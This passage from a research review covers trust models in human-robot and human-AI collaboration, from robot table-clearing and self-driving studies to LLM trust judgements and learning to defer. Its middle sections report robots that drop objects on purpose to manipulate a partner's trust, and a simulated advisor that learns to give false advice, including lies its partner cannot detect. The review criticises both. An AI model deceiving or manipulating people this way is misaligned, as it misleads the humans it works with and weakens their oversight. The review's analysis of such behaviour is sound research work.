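| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | She takes it | P(lets it try), belief 0.6 | P(lets it try), belief 0.9 |
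|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Trust makes by far the biggest difference for the glass, so building trust first can be worthwhile. Oddly, because a bottle is worth only one point, the formula caps the probability of letting the robot try it at 0.73, even for someone who is certain the robot will succeed. Someone who believes the robot has a 0.9 probability of success is less likely to leave it a bottle than a glass.

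Chen and colleagues fitted both parts to usable data from 222 of the 231 participants they recruited online. Each participant watched videos of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, saw the result and answered four questions about trust, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another.

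The model with trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than one in which beliefs about the robot never changed, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40. The observed choices are roughly 20 times as probable under the trust model, but it also has at least three more parameters. Akaike's criterion, a common rule of thumb, deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which would cancel the gain of about 3.

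The tests of the robot's behaviour gave clearer results. In an online test with 201 people, teams earned significantly more points when the robot accounted for trust in its planning than when it ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006). People also stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Twenty other people worked with a real robot, ten in each condition, and the difference was again significant (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). Nobody stopped the robot that accounted for trust from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

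The robot never failed in these tests, so any method that encouraged people to leave it alone would have raised the score. The two robots also took the objects in different orders. A robot that always took the bottles first and the glass last might have done as well without estimating anyone's trust. The experiments therefore give stronger support for starting with low-risk objects than for inferring trust from a person's behaviour.

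### Trust ratings and reliance

A model can predict trust ratings accurately and still be of little use to a robot if the ratings don't predict what people do. Guo and Yang tested their model only against ratings, so its small error is not direct evidence of how well it predicts reliance.

In Xu's study, participants flew the same routes twice. Their trust ratings changed the second time, but how often they took over did not reliably differ. Across all sessions, ratings were strongly related to the rate of takeovers and only weakly to how often the vision program failed. Trust ratings are therefore informative about reliance, although a supervisor's rating can change while her behaviour stays much the same.

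The table-clearing tests showed the opposite pattern. People stepped in less often with the trust-planning robot, but their average trust did not develop significantly differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes have an especially strong effect, so a robot that clears the glass at the start gains a lot of trust from the people who let it. An average over the whole task may also hide how much a person trusts the robot when it reaches for the glass, which matters most.

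Lee's result suggests that trust and reliance are only loosely linked because reliance depends on how a person's trust compares with their self-confidence. Workload or attention often affects reliance too. When a robot needs to predict whether someone will step in, it may be better to model that directly and use trust only where it improves the prediction.

The Beta model assumes that the person sees at once whether the machine has succeeded, which may not hold for assistants built on language models. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may never learn that it left out a clause. Suppose that an assistant is right 80% of the time and that the user notices only a quarter of its errors. To her, it seems right 95% of the time. Even if she gives failures twice the weight of successes, her trust will settle at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90, which is well above the assistant's true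 reliability. If she noticed every error, the same weights would bring her trust to 0.67, and she would trust the assistant too little instead of too much.

The user's behaviour is also harder to interpret than a hand reaching for a glass. If she pastes an answer into a report, she may be relying on the AI, or she may have checked the answer elsewhere first. A model that counts every accepted answer as a sign of trust would not distinguish users who check answers from those who don't.

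### Failing on purpose

The trust-POMDP maximises points, and more trust doesn't always mean more points. Chen and colleagues examined a case where the robot drops the glass nine times in ten. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets the robot try, so the best outcome is for her to take the glass herself. The robot therefore reaches for the glass first, while her trust is still low and she is most likely to step in.

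In the next version of the task, the robot could also fail deliberately, and clearing a bottle earned 0.3 points instead of 1. The computed policy starts with the fish can, partly to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If she stops it, the robot infers that her trust is already low and goes on to the glass. If she lets it continue, the robot infers that her trust is high and drops the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, so that she will be more likely to intervene.

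The size of the rewards explains this behaviour. Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. Ignoring the small discount for delay, this is worthwhile if it makes her less likely to leave the glass to the robot, by more than about 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the reduction would have to exceed 38 percentage points. Staged failure is therefore worthwhile only when the sacrificed task is worth very little compared with the accident it may prevent.

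This result comes from 10,000 simulated runs, with no human participants. The policy that maximised points scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The difference is statistically reliable, but it doesn't show what the deliberate failures contributed, because the two policies differed in their goals as well as in the order of their actions. A fairer test would compare two robots that both maximise points, only one of which can fail on purpose.

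The result also depends on how the model treats early and late failures. In the fitted model, a failure costs more trust when trust is high, so the trust-maximising robot tries the glass at once, before there is much trust to lose. Yet Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Munjal Desai and others in which early failures left people with much lower trust than late ones. The Beta model can accommodate both findings. In that model, the loss from a failure is

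trust × w_f / (α + β + w_f),

so it grows with trust but shrinks with experience. The trust-POMDP can't represent the effect of experience, because it keeps only the current level of trust.

Many readers will object that a robot manipulates its partner when it drops bottles on purpose. It creates false evidence about its abilities because it expects her to act on that evidence. This is still manipulation even though she makes the right decision about the glass, because her reason for it is false. She also hasn't agreed to the method, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that the robot could lift the bottles all along.

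One can defend the robot's behaviour because it shares the person's goal, the sacrifice is small, and the arm that Chen and colleagues used can't speak. Flight instructors also simulate failures, and most people consider that good training, but student pilots know that it may happen. A robot could ask for similar consent by announcing a practice round in which it will show what goes wrong.

Staged failure lowers trust in the robot as a whole, including its handling of bottles, where it deserves trust. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modelling trust as a single number is a limitation. If the person judges bottles and glasses separately, as people with specific trust do, she will learn little about the robot's handling of the glass from seeing it drop bottles, and may respond only by taking over the bottles. The model also has no outcome for a failure that she recognises as deliberate,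 so the planner can't account for the harm that discovery would do.

### Other ways to adjust trust

The most direct alternative is for a robot with a screen or a voice to warn her that it will probably drop the glass. This wastes no bottles and affects only her trust in its handling of glasses. The planner already needs the failure rate to decide whether to stage a failure, so it can use the same information to give an honest warning. The experiments on confidence labels described earlier show that a person must also know what a warning means in practice. A person who has heard too many needless warnings may also ignore this one. Even so, an honest warning should be the first choice for any machine that can give one.

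In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) propose that a robot build trust by doing what its supervisor expects or by explaining why it won't. For every task, the robot can choose a plan she will fully understand, a lower-cost compromise or the lowest-cost plan. The less she trusts it, the more often she monitors it and the sooner she stops a plan that surprises her. Suppose the expected plan costs 10, the lowest-cost plan costs 7 and an interruption adds 10. If she monitors half the time and always interrupts a surprising plan, the lowest-cost plan costs 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 on average, so the robot should do what she expects. If she monitors only a fifth of the time, that plan costs 9 on average and becomes the better choice.

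This approach does not require the robot to pretend, but the robot uses the trust it has earned to act in ways the supervisor understands less and checks less often. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct. If that model is wrong, the robot will make mistakes when the supervisor has largely stopped watching.

Designers can also set explicit limits on trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a self-driving car that must visit three junctions in order. The driver's trust must not fall below 2 on the seven-point scale during the trip, and there must be at least an even chance that it is 6 or higher at the end. The planner looks for the route most likely to meet these conditions. Such limits make the designer's intentions clear, but the ones in this example only set minimum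 levels of trust. A car could meet them by choosing roads where it performs well, which would leave the driver overestimating how well it handles other roads. A requirement for calibrated trust would also need an upper limit based on what the car can do.

Adding trust to the robot's reward may not prevent deception either. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a version of the card game Cheat, in which a player puts cards face down and may lie about what they are. A robot that knows whether the opponent is lying advises its partner whether to challenge. The simulated partner tends to do the opposite of its advice when his trust in the robot is low. A robot rewarded only for winning learned to exploit this by giving false advice, a tactic the paper calls reverse psychology.

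To stop this tactic from destroying the partner's trust, Yu and colleagues give the robot extra reward for trust, but only when it estimates the partner's trust at 0.5 or lower. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formula and the discussion of the results both support this reading.) If the partner challenges a lying opponent, the cards are turned over and the partner sees that the robot's advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and nobody challenges him, the cards stay face down and the partner can't discover that the advice was false.

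| Robot's reward | False advice that could be exposed | False advice that stayed hidden | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 3,484 | 454 | 74% |
| Winning, plus trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 68% |
| Winning, plus trust when it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 63% |

Yu and colleagues see the last row as a good balance between trust and performance. The robot gave less false advice in total, but about three times as much false advice that its partner could never discover. Performance also fell. Random advice led to correct decisions 61% of the time, almost as often as the new method. When trust was low, random advice did better than the new method, with 53% of decisions correct against 42%.

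Yu and colleagues tested only simulated players, and the robot's lying works because their simulated partner does the opposite of what a distrusted robot advises. They describe an earlier study by Guo, Shi and Yang that also considered a partner who ignores such a robot, and lying to that partner would gain nothing. Real people may respond in either way. But if a robot's reward depends on how much its partner trusts it, deception lowers that reward only when the partner finds out. To get honest advice, a designer would have to penalise false advice directly, which is possible in this simulation because it records what information the robot had each time it gave advice.

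## How an AI's trust in a human is modelled, and how the two directions are joined

The models described so far estimate what a person thinks of a machine, but a machine may also have to judge how far it can rely on the person. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) describes a worker and a robot arm taking apart an electric car's battery. The worker positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. If she has put the battery the wrong way round, the robot's screwdriver may hit one of its modules.

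An estimate of the worker's reliability lets the robot decide when to check the battery's position. Without one, it must either check every time, which slows the work, or never check. In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point for each check and 50 points for hitting a module. If p is the probability that the worker has positioned the battery correctly, the robot loses an average of 50 × (1 − p) points when it skips the check, so it should skip only when p is above 0.98.

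Machine trust can consist of just such an estimate and a rule that uses it to decide when to rely on the human. The robot is vulnerable only in the sense that a designer has set a penalty of 50 points for a broken module.

### Capabilities and task requirements

The robot may have to make the estimate p without ever having seen this worker handle this type of battery. To allow for this, *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes people, robots and tasks on the same scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and represents one capability, such as steadiness of hand. A person or robot has some level of each capability, and a task requires some minimum level. The model is bi-directional because either the person or the robot can be the one who trusts.

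Trust in an agent for a particular task is the probability that the agent will succeed at it. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so the model averages over everything the agent's capability might be:

trust = ∫ P(success | λ, r) × belief(λ) dλ,

where λ is the agent's capability and r is the level that the task requires. For one capability,

P(success | λ, r) = [1 / (1 + e^(β(r − λ)))]^ζ.

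The parameter β sets how sharply the probability of success rises as capability passes the requirement, and ζ sets how demanding the trusting agent is. If capability equals the requirement, the probability is 0.5 when ζ is 1 and 0.25 when ζ is 2. For a task that needs several capabilities, the model computes this probability for each one and multiplies the results.

To model a person's trust, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fit β and ζ to that person's ratings. To model a robot's trust, they let β grow without limit, because they assume that a robot lacks a person's subjective biases. The curve then becomes a step, so the agent succeeds if its capability is above the requirement and fails if it is below.

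The belief takes a simple form. The capability lies somewhere between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, and every value in between is equally likely. With the step function, trust is 1 for any task that requires no more than ℓ and 0 for any task that requires u or more. Between the limits,

trust = (u − r) / (u − ℓ).

Each outcome can move one of the limits to the level the task required. A success inside the interval raises the lower limit, and a failure inside it reduces the upper limit. A success above the interval raises the upper limit, and a failure below it reduces the lower limit. A success below the interval or a failure above it changes neither limit, because the model already predicted it.

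Suppose a robot must decide whether to rely on a new worker for a task that requires a steadiness of 0.8. It has no information about her at first, so its belief about her steadiness covers the whole scale.

| What the robot observes | Lower limit | Upper limit | Trust for the 0.8 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| She succeeds at a task requiring 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |
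| She fails at a task requiring 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33 |
| She fails at a task requiring 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The robot ends up with an estimate for a task it has never seen her attempt. OPTIMo and the Beta model can't provide one, because they track trust in an agent's performance of a single kind of task. The last row also shows that the interval can widen. When she fails at something the robot had rated as easy for her, its trust in her falls and its estimate becomes less certain.

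### What the test covered

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model with people doing the trusting. The 284 participants, recruited online, rated how much sensing and processing each of four driving tasks demands of a self-driving car. They then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks. After each video, they used a seven-point scale to rate their trust in the car to carry out the fourth.

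On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, or a little more than one point on the participants' scale. A model by Soh and colleagues, which estimates how similar two tasks are from their written descriptions, was off by 0.220, and a linear model similar to OPTIMo was off by 0.280. On a second score, where lower is better and a model that always predicted 0.5 would get 0.693, the three models scored 0.593, 0.619 and 0.672, so the one similar to OPTIMo barely improved on a constant guess.

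OPTIMo was designed for one task at a time, so this is a hard test for it. The comparison with Soh and colleagues' model is closer, but only the capability model received each participant's ratings of how demanding the tasks were. Some of the capability model's lead may come from this extra information rather than its equations. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing these ratings is a drawback, since someone has to rate every task on every scale before the model can make predictions about it.

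The model of the machine's trust in a human has less support, because the researchers tested it only in simulation. They invented an agent with two unspecified capabilities that never changed, and gave it random tasks. The agent usually succeeded when both capabilities met a task's requirements and usually failed otherwise. The simulated robot's estimate of the agent became more accurate as it saw more tasks. This shows that the method can recover capabilities when the model's assumptions hold, but not that they hold for people. A real worker gets tired during a shift and improves over a month, so there may be no fixed capabilities to estimate.

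### When one event moves the estimate too far

The simulation used a slower method instead of the interval update from the table above. The robot sorts past tasks by what they required, calculates the success rate for each group and chooses the limits that best fit those rates. A few cases show why a robot might need this method.

Suppose a new worker succeeds by luck at a task that requires 0.9. The lower limit rises to 0.9, and trust for the 0.8 task rises from 0.2 to 1. If she then fails at the 0.8 task, the lower limit drops only to 0.8, and trust for that task is still 1. An unlucky mistake has the opposite effect. If her first task requires 0.7 and she fails, trust for the 0.8 task falls to zero. If she then succeeds at the 0.8 task, the upper limit rises to 0.8, but trust for that task is still zero. A gentler curve than the step would make these results less extreme, but the researchers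 propose the step for robots.

Failures cause a further problem when a task needs more than one capability. A worker who succeeds must have had enough of every capability, but one who fails may have lacked only one, and the interval update can count the failure against all of them. Suppose a task requires 0.7 for strength and 0.5 for attention, and a new worker fails because the battery is too heavy. The upper limits on her strength and attention drop to 0.7 and 0.5. The robot now predicts that she will fail any task that requires an attention level of 0.5 or more, although she may have been paying perfect attention.

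Under the same assumptions, Bayes' rule gives a much smaller drop. Before the task, the probability that her attention is at least 0.5 is 0.5, and the probability that her strength is at least 0.7 is 0.3. She fails with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, and in 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of all cases she fails although her attention was sufficient. The failure therefore justifies lowering the probability that her attention is at least 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41, whereas the interval update lowers it to zero. The interval update is more practical because it needs only two numbers per capability. An exact calculation would also have to record that if her attention was good, her strength probably wasn't.

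How a designer describes a task also affects trust. For a worker with no record, trust starts at 0.5 if the task requires 0.5 of one capability. If the designer instead describes the same task as requiring 0.5 of each of three capabilities, trust starts at 0.5³, or 0.125, even though the worker and the work are the same.

The slower method avoids most of the sudden jumps because one lucky success hardly changes a success rate, but it needs far more data. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues divided their two scales into a grid of 100 cells, so even ten observations per cell would require 1,000 tasks. A factory robot might collect these in a few weeks, but a household robot would probably never collect enough.

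### Competence, willingness and physical work

A person may be able to do something and still not do it. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues intend their scales to cover skill as well as qualities such as honesty and benevolence, which they argue a robot needs to consider when judging people. Their experiment measured only sensing and processing, so the use of these other qualities remains untested.

Willingness doesn't fit the scales very well either. The model assumes that someone who can manage a demanding task can also manage an easier one. A worker may be happy to position a heavy battery and refuse to sweep the floor, which is easier but which she considers someone else's job. A simple alternative is to estimate the two separately:

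P(she does it) = P(she can) × P(she will, if she can).

A skilled worker who is often busy might have 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and a keen beginner 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A robot that records only outcomes can't distinguish them, even though it should ask the skilled worker at a better moment and offer the beginner some help.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers, some of which model intentions explicitly. In one, by Dubey and Kumar, a robot judges both the capability and the intention of another robot as a partner in planning a route. Vinanzi's earlier robots use a Bayesian network to represent what a human partner knows and intends, so they can distinguish helpers from people trying to trick them, who may also know the right answer but won't give it.

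In close physical work, a robot's trust in a person can also be based on how the person moves. According to the review, Wang and colleagues (2022 and 2023) compute a robot arm's trust in its co-worker as a weighted sum of several measures, including safety, smoothness, and physical and cognitive performance. Another measure is how close the arm comes to a singularity, a position in which it cannot move in some direction. The robot and the person follow a path or track a moving target together, and in the 2023 study the method reduced the person's workload.

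A weighted sum is easy to understand, but it lets high scores offset a dangerously low one. Suppose the five measures count equally, and a worker scores 0.2 for safety and 0.95 for everything else. The weighted sum gives a high trust score of 0.80. If the robot multiplied the scores, as Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model does with probabilities, the result would be about 0.16. For a robot that can injure someone, the lower figure seems a better guide to whether it should slow down.

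In later work that the review also describes, Alhaji and colleagues simulated a robot that heads for a target while avoiding a person moving through the same space. The robot's trust depends on how predictable the person is and on whether the situation is risky. Predictability is a reasonable basis for deciding how much room to leave her, but it would be a poor basis for judging her work, since a worker who makes a sudden detour may have just seen a spill on the floor.

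### Planning without a trust variable

Lee and colleagues, whose shopping robot estimates both a person's goal and her abilities, did without a separate trust variable. Their robot plans from its estimates directly. The model splits the effect of an action into two parts:

P(next state | action) = Σ P(next state | outcome) × P(outcome | action),

where the outcome is success or failure. The first part describes the world, such as what happens to a can when someone drops it. The second describes the agent's capability. A designer can therefore replace one person with another without changing the model of the world.

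The robot estimates each capability by counting successes and failures, much as the Beta model does for human trust, so a single lucky event changes the estimate only modestly. But the robot keeps separate counts for separate actions, so it can't infer from watching the person lift a heavy bag of flour that she can lift a light one. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model makes that inference immediately, but it is prone to the jumps described above. A better model would probably keep counts and share some of the evidence between similar tasks.

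Lee and colleagues found some evidence that people trusted this robot more, even though it never estimated their trust. The robot also has no separate variable for its own trust in the person, and it isn't clear that it needs one. In Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' sense, a machine's trust in a person is a probability computed from the machine's belief about her capabilities, so a planner that already uses this belief gains no information from a separate trust variable. However, the machine can't compute a person's trust in it from its beliefs about her capabilities.

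A named trust score may still be useful because an engineer can display it, set a limit on it or investigate why it fell. Doing so is much harder with a belief that is internal to a planner.

### How many models run both ways

The review by Vinanzi and colleagues gives an idea of how much work exists in each direction. They started with 1,916 search results for 2013 to 2023 and kept the papers that proposed a mathematical model of trust for a robot or software agent and tested it in some form.

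| What the machine estimates | Papers |
|---|---|
| Another agent's trust in the machine | 51 |
| The machine's own trust in another agent | 40 |
| Both | 10 |

Machine trust is less neglected than early papers on the subject suggest. Of the 50 papers that include it, 40 cover trust in humans and 12 cover trust in other robots, with two covering both. Seventeen of the 40 use the person's task performance as an input, and far fewer use other behaviour, such as hesitation.

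The two-way models form a narrow group. Six of the ten papers have Rahman or Saeidi as first author, and six of the ten tested their models only in simulation. All ten models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same trust score, with no measure of its uncertainty. If two workers have equal scores, a robot with such a model can't distinguish one it has watched a thousand times from one it has watched twice.

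The count depends on what the reviewers included. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model isn't among the 101, perhaps because the reviewers kept only the latest of several similar papers by the same researchers. A 2022 paper by Azevedo-Sa's group does appear under machine trust. Lee and colleagues' model is also missing. The search ended in December 2023, before many researchers had begun to build agents on language models.

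The review found a weakness in how researchers evaluate machine trust. About a quarter of the papers, mainly those in which the robot trusts the person, measure success by the trust score that their own model computes. A score that rises when the person does well shows little more than that the programmers implemented their formula correctly. Machine trust is a prediction about observable events, so a better test is to compare it with the person's actual results, a direct check that is not available for human trust. If a robot predicts a 0.8 probability of success on each of a hundred tasks, the person should succeed at about 80 of them.

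### Joining the two directions

The simplest way to join the two directions is to use the same equation for both. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model can estimate the person's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the person, with different parameters for each. Neither estimate affects the other. The researchers suggest that a future robot could use both estimates to decide who should do which task.

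Other researchers have represented mutual trust as a single variable that depends on how well both partners perform. This loses information that a robot would need. If the variable were an average, a team whose members perform at 0.9 and 0.3 would get the same score as a team whose members both perform at 0.6, although in the first team one partner should do more of the checking.

Alhaji and colleagues object to using the same model for the person and the robot, because the two trust for different reasons. In their proposal, the person's trust depends on many factors that researchers still have to identify for close physical work. The robot's trust depends on its objectives, with the person's safety first and task performance second. They also propose that each side's trust should influence the other's, and describe this as two connected cycles.

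In one cycle, the robot gives the person assurances that it is working properly, her trust in it changes, and the robot observes how this affects her behaviour. In the other, the person gives assurances by paying attention, preparing the battery correctly and following the safety rules. The robot's trust in her changes, and she sees the effect in its behaviour. A robot with low trust might move more slowly or press less hard, and return to normal when its trust recovers. Alhaji and colleagues expect that her assurances won't add to her workload, because she should be doing these things anyway.

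Alhaji and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes trust a worker less because she trusts it too much, whereas people often trust someone more when that person shows trust in them. She may put her hand near the screwdriver, or leave the robot to deal with rusty screws that it can't recognise.

Under an invented rule for such a link, the robot might lower its trust in the worker by half the gap between her trust in it and its reliability. Suppose it handles rusty screws correctly 80% of the time, while her behaviour suggests that she trusts it at 0.96. The robot would then subtract 0.08, and its estimate of the probability that she positions the battery correctly would fall from 0.99 to 0.91. That is below the threshold of 0.98 in the earlier example, so the robot would start checking the battery again.

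This response may be a mistake. Her trust in the robot's handling of screws is very weak evidence of how well she positions batteries, but stronger evidence of whether she will notice a jammed screw. A robot that estimated these two abilities separately could lower only its estimate of how well she notices jams, and ask her to watch the next screw. A robot that links two overall trust scores can't do this, and may check work that was never in doubt.

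Alhaji and colleagues planned an experiment to find the relevant factors. Participants would wear a mixed-reality headset and work with a simulated arm, which can't hurt anyone. Their paper reports no results, so the claim that high human trust should lower robot trust is still a hypothesis.

### How language models judge people

A language model can judge a person it has never worked with. If a bank employee asks it how much to lend an applicant, the amount it suggests implies a degree of trust in that applicant, even if nobody asked for a trust score. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, call this "emulated trust" and measure it in five models made by OpenAI and Google.

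Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations in which they described people to AI models. Each person was high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' theory, and they also varied the person's age, gender and religion. The models then rated a senior manager, set the size of a business loan or a donation, chose how many days to travel with a guide, or decided how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. Lerman and Dover also gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

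The descriptions shifted the models' responses in broadly the same direction as people's, but more strongly. Describing the manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the models' scores by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. In the babysitter scenario, competence correlated with the hours granted at 0.825 for GPT-5 and 0.478 for people. In the donation scenario, the three traits and the demographic details explained almost none of the variation in what people gave.

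People's judgements of the three traits were also closely related. Someone who seemed competent tended to seem kind and honest too, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models' ratings of the traits were less closely related. That could be an advantage, since a competent person isn't necessarily honest, or it may only mean that the models follow the wording of each description more literally. Lerman and Dover note that the models rated the traits and made the decision in the same session, which could strengthen the link between the ratings and the decision.

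The biases appeared mainly in the scenarios that involved money. In the loan scenario, most models suggested about $5,000 more on average for a man than for a woman. Describing the applicant as Jewish instead of Christian raised the suggested loan by about $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. In the donation scenario, being 60 instead of 20 raised the suggested amount by up to $1,700. There was little demographic bias in the babysitter and guide scenarios, although one of Google's models trusted an older guide less. The models also differed, so a bank couldn't assume that the results of testing one would apply to another.

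Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' biases were stronger and more systematic than people's. But their study could detect bias more easily in the models. It averaged about 1,700 simulations per model in each scenario, but only about 200 people per scenario if they were evenly divided. A moderate human bias could go unnoticed in a sample that small. Repeated runs of one model will also agree with each other more than 200 different people do. The $5,000 gap is a serious problem for a lender whatever people would have done, because one model can apply the same bias to every applicant.

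The language models based these judgements on a short description of a stranger and received no information about whether she repaid the loan. By contrast, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' robot starts with a neutral estimate of a co-worker and updates it from outcomes, and its equations don't include religion or gender. A combined system could lose this advantage if a designer used a language model to set a new worker's starting estimate from her staff profile. The model's biases would then influence the robot's decisions until there was enough evidence to correct the estimate.

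### Unfair distrust

A machine can also treat people unfairly without using any demographic information. Suppose a factory has 200 workers, of whom 190 succeed at a task 90% of the time and 10 succeed 40% of the time. If a robot stops relying on anyone who fails on their first attempt, it will on average exclude 19 of the reliable workers and 6 of the 10 less reliable ones, so about three quarters of the people it distrusts will be reliable.

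More evidence would correct most of these errors, but distrust can prevent the robot from collecting it. Under the interval update, a worker who fails her first task at a level of 0.7 gets a trust score of zero for everything at that level or above. She could raise the upper limit only by succeeding at a harder task, and a robot that follows its own estimate will never assign her one. Too much trust is corrected more easily, because the robot continues to see the person's work. A designer can make distrust easier to correct by letting the robot occasionally offer harder tasks when a failure would do little harm, or by giving failures less weight as they age.

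Some errors affect particular groups more than others. A robot that treats unpredictable movement as a sign of unreliability may distrust a worker with a tremor or a limp, even if her work is excellent. It may also distrust people whose attention its camera fails to register. Testing only the model's average accuracy would hide these differences, so Vinanzi and colleagues recommend fairness audits and diverse participants.

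They also argue that people should know when a machine is assessing them and be able to understand and challenge the result. Following a method called value-sensitive design, they suggest involving users in deciding what counts as a meaningful error. This matters in the battery example, where the robot may record a failure when the worker puts the battery down to help a colleague, because its log shows only that the battery was in the wrong place and not why she put it there.

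Alhaji and colleagues say they aim to allow for unwanted human errors, not to judge the person. That description is fair when the robot only decides whether to check the battery, since an unjustified check delays the worker by a few seconds. It would not be fair if her employer used the same trust score to decide who keeps a job, a risk that driver profiles also carry.

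## Deciding who decides

When a person and an AI system can both do a task, estimating their reliability isn't enough to decide which of them should do it. Suppose a radiologist and a program can both read a hospital's chest X-rays. The hospital can use the same division of work for every film, or a rule that picks a reader for each one. Either way, one of them makes the whole decision, whereas a car can blend the driver's steering input with its own.

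### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their best-known contribution is the ten-step scale of automation mentioned earlier, which Gao and colleagues reproduce in full.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help |
| 2 | offers a complete set of options |
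| 3 | narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | suggests one option |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person |

O'Neill and colleagues later grouped levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial autonomy, and 7 to 10 as high autonomy. That grouping hides an important difference between levels 5 and 6. If the radiologist leaves the room, the program holds its report until she returns at level 5 but sends it without her at level 6.

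A single level also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One program might measure the heart's outline and estimate the risk of disease but leave the diagnosis to the radiologist. Another might leave the reading to her, then file the report and book the follow-up scan. Both designs are partly automated, but the first can mislead her about the film, while the second can send a correct reading to the wrong patient.

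Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes. That order makes sense if, as they argue, automation changes people's work rather than just replacing part of it.

Even four levels describe a fixed arrangement. A hospital that sets decision-making to level 4 gets one suggestion for every film, whether the film is easy or baffling. A program that silently handles six films in ten and passes on the other four without comment works at level 10 for the six and level 1 for the four, so its average level of 6.4 doesn't describe how it treats any film.

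### The deferral rule

A deferral rule chooses a reader film by film. The program passes a film to the radiologist if

P(she is right) − cost of asking > P(the AI is right),

where both probabilities refer to that particular film. A cost of 0.05 means that asking her is worthwhile only if it brings more than five extra correct readings per hundred films. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the rule without the cost, and explains that an expert may outperform even the best possible program because she may have knowledge that the program lacks. The patient may have told her about an old injury, for example.

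Suppose half the films are routine and the other half show implants or the results of earlier surgery. The accuracies below are invented.

| Films | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 85% | 95% (AI) |
| Implants or surgery | 70% | 90% | 90% (radiologist) |
| All films | 82.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

Deferral is 5 percentage points more accurate than the radiologist alone and 10 points more accurate than the AI alone, although neither has become better at reading films. It also takes half as much of her time. With a penalty of 0.05 for each film she is asked to read, the net score is 82.5 for either reader alone and 90 for deferral. If the penalty is above 0.20, the program should keep every film, because the penalty is then larger than her advantage over the AI on the difficult half.

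The gain depends on sorting the films correctly. If the program sends one film in three of each type to the wrong reader, accuracy falls to 87.5%, the same as if the radiologist had read every film. With more sorting errors than that, accuracy is lower than if she had worked alone.

### Training the AI and the rule together

In practice, nobody hands the program a table of accuracies. Learning-to-defer methods estimate the rule from past cases for which researchers have the correct answer and the expert's answer. In the joint version, they train a classifier, which reads the film, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass it on. The quantity to minimise is the average of

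(1 − r) × (AI wrong) + r × (expert wrong),

where r is 1 if the rejector defers the film and 0 otherwise, and each "wrong" is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The AI's errors count only on films that it keeps.

Joint training can therefore produce a classifier that is less accurate on its own. Suppose the program is too small to do well on every film, and an alternative version gets 98% of routine films right but only 50% of difficult ones. Its accuracy alone is 74%, so ordinary training would reject it. With the radiologist taking the difficult films, the team scores (98 + 90) / 2 = 94%, which beats the 92.5% above. This benefit comes from the program's limits, since a classifier with unlimited capacity and data would give the most probable answer for every film, whether or not anyone else was available.

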